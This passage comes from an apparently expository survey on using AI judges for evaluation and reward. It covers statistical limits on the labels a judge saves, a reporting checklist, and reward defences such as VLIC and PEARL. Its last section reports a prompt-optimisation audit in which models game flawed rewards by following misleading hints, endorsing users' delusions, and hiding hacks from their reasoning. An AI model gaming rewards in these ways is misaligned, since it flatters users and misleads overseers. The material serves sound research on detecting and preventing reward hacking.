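This condition is easier to meet than it sounds. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge that passes every answer agrees with people 90% of the time but saves no human labels. Another judge with the same agreement can carry more information. Suppose it rejects all 100 wrong answers in a set of 1,000, along with 100 of the 900 right ones. Its agreement is still 90%, but its ρ² is 0.44, so each human label is worth up to 1.8 labels without the judge.

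The proof covers pass-or-fail labels from random samples and methods that give unbiased estimates. It doesn't apply when judging is much easier than the task. This may be true of generated images, since it is often easier to see that a hand has six fingers than to draw one correctly. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, one label could be as informative as up to four labels used without the judge. Labelling different groups of outputs separately can also help, though Dorner and colleagues found that for leading models this rarely reduced the number of labels needed by more than a further factor of two.

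In practice, the savings were usually smaller than the limit. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, the best possible saving stayed below a factor of two except when leading models of the time judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. It also stayed below two when GPT-4 judged chatbot answers. These results come from 2024 text models, but the mathematics applies to any pass-or-fail judge.

Dorner and colleagues also show that a high agreement rate guarantees little about a ranking. A judge that agrees with people on 85% of outputs can still score each model up to 15 points too high or too low. Without further information, its ranking of two models is reliable only if their true scores differ by more than 30 points.

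### What to report

Fiedler's checklist for judged results follows from these failures. Researchers should state whether a score is raw or corrected, and by which method. They should give the number of human labels and say whether the error rates come from one model's outputs or from each model's separately. They should also report the judge's error rates and the difference between models, all with intervals, and say which sources of chance the intervals cover. If the judge is poor, or much better on one model than on another, researchers should make a weaker claim.

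The checklist doesn't cover how the outputs were produced. For an optimised model, readers also need to know what supplied the reward, what selected the outputs, and how similar each was to the final judge.

### Defences built into the reward

Some methods try to prevent hacking during training instead of correcting the score afterwards. A defence that works on a fixed set of outputs may fail once a model trains against it. Of the defences described earlier, pairwise rewards were tested against an image generator during its training, and question splitting was tested against a search. The judges trained on minimally edited answers were tested only on fixed test sets.

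A reference answer is the simplest defence. It helped judges in the planted-error tests, which used fixed outputs, but it didn't prevent the collapse into near-empty replies during training. A reference helps only if the judge compares the response with it.

*VLIC* (Sargent, Gao and colleagues, 2025) combines a reference with a second scorer to train an image compressor. The compressor reconstructs each image twice, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judges which version is closer to the original, which serves as the reference. Gemini compares each pair in both orders and over several random seeds. The researchers use the pair only if LPIPS, an older measure of how different two images look, also rates that version as closer.

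On one set of compressed images, Gemini agreed with human choices 83.8% of the time and LPIPS 92.3%. If their errors were independent, keeping only the pairs on which Gemini and LPIPS agree would discard about a fifth of the pairs, and 98% of the rest would match the human choice. This would not remove errors caused by a preference that both share.

The researchers did test this defence under continued optimisation, collecting new reconstructions every 250 steps over 8,000 steps. People then rated the results. At the two compression levels tested, the combined reward led LPIPS alone by 20 and 9 Elo points, which correspond to expected win rates of about 53% and 51%. Sargent and colleagues report that the combination also beat Gemini alone, the more relevant comparison for judge hacking. LPIPS needs the original image, so the method doesn't transfer to prompts that many different pictures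 could satisfy.

*Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), or PEARL, replaces descriptions of the image with a checklist of short questions. The paper argues that long descriptions are easy to exploit because their scores depend on phrasing and repetition. PEARL derives the checklist from the original question and its answer, and each item tests a skill such as counting objects or reading a trend.

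PEARL uses the checklist as a hard gate, so the model gets credit for its reasoning only if it first gets the visual facts right. Suppose the task is to say how many locks the owners of three bicycles need, and one checklist question is how many bicycles there are. If the reward were 0.7 for the final answer plus 0.3 for the checklist, a model that miscounted the bicycles but guessed the right answer would still get 0.7, whereas with the gate it gets nothing.

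PEARL applies the gate during training, so the model could learn ways around it. The gate can't catch a visual error that no question covers, and the experiments on response anchoring suggest that passing it doesn't prove the model used what it saw. If the gate is so strict that every response in a GRPO group fails and gets zero reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that image.

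### Prompt optimisation as an audit

Biddulph and Carroll proposed a way to find exploits before or after training. They optimise the model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives with every task, instead of its weights. A second language model reads a batch of responses with their rewards and rewrites the prompt to increase the reward. If the new prompt scores better, it joins a pool of candidates for further rewriting. Because the strategy has to be written in the prompt, a developer can read it.

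They tested this on three text-only tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. The first was the word-chain task. In the second, some multiple-choice questions came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and following the hint earned the reward. In the third, the reward favoured agreeing with users' delusions, but only if the users trusted AI. Qwen3-30B-A3B did the tasks, and GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the prompts.

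Prompts that led to frequent hacking usually described the exploit. Models that had learned to hack through reinforcement learning mentioned it less consistently in their written reasoning. Reinforcement learning also needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many responses as the method to converge, so the method is practical for auditing a reward before a full training run.

The researchers then had a language model delete the instructions that described the exploit, leaving the useful ones in place. Hacking fell and true quality rose. They tested the cleaned prompts without optimising them again, and further optimisation against the same reward would probably bring the exploit back.

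The audit has several limitations. In two of the three tasks, no prompt fully matched the reward that reinforcement learning achieved, so the audit could miss exploits that take longer to learn. In most of the experiments, the researchers also told the prompt-writing models to look for exploits, because the models seemed reluctant to suggest them. And if a model already has a bad habit, the habit may not appear in the optimised prompt, because no instruction is needed to produce it. In an early version of the word-chain task, the model rarely criticised itself under any prompt, so the optimised prompts didn't tell it not to.

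These experiments did not use images, but the method should also work for image generation. A developer could optimise the instructions for an image generator against an MLLM judge and check whether the instructions begin to include requests for the prompt's words to appear in the picture. Subtler visual changes, such as a gradual drift towards darker images, may never appear in the instructions.
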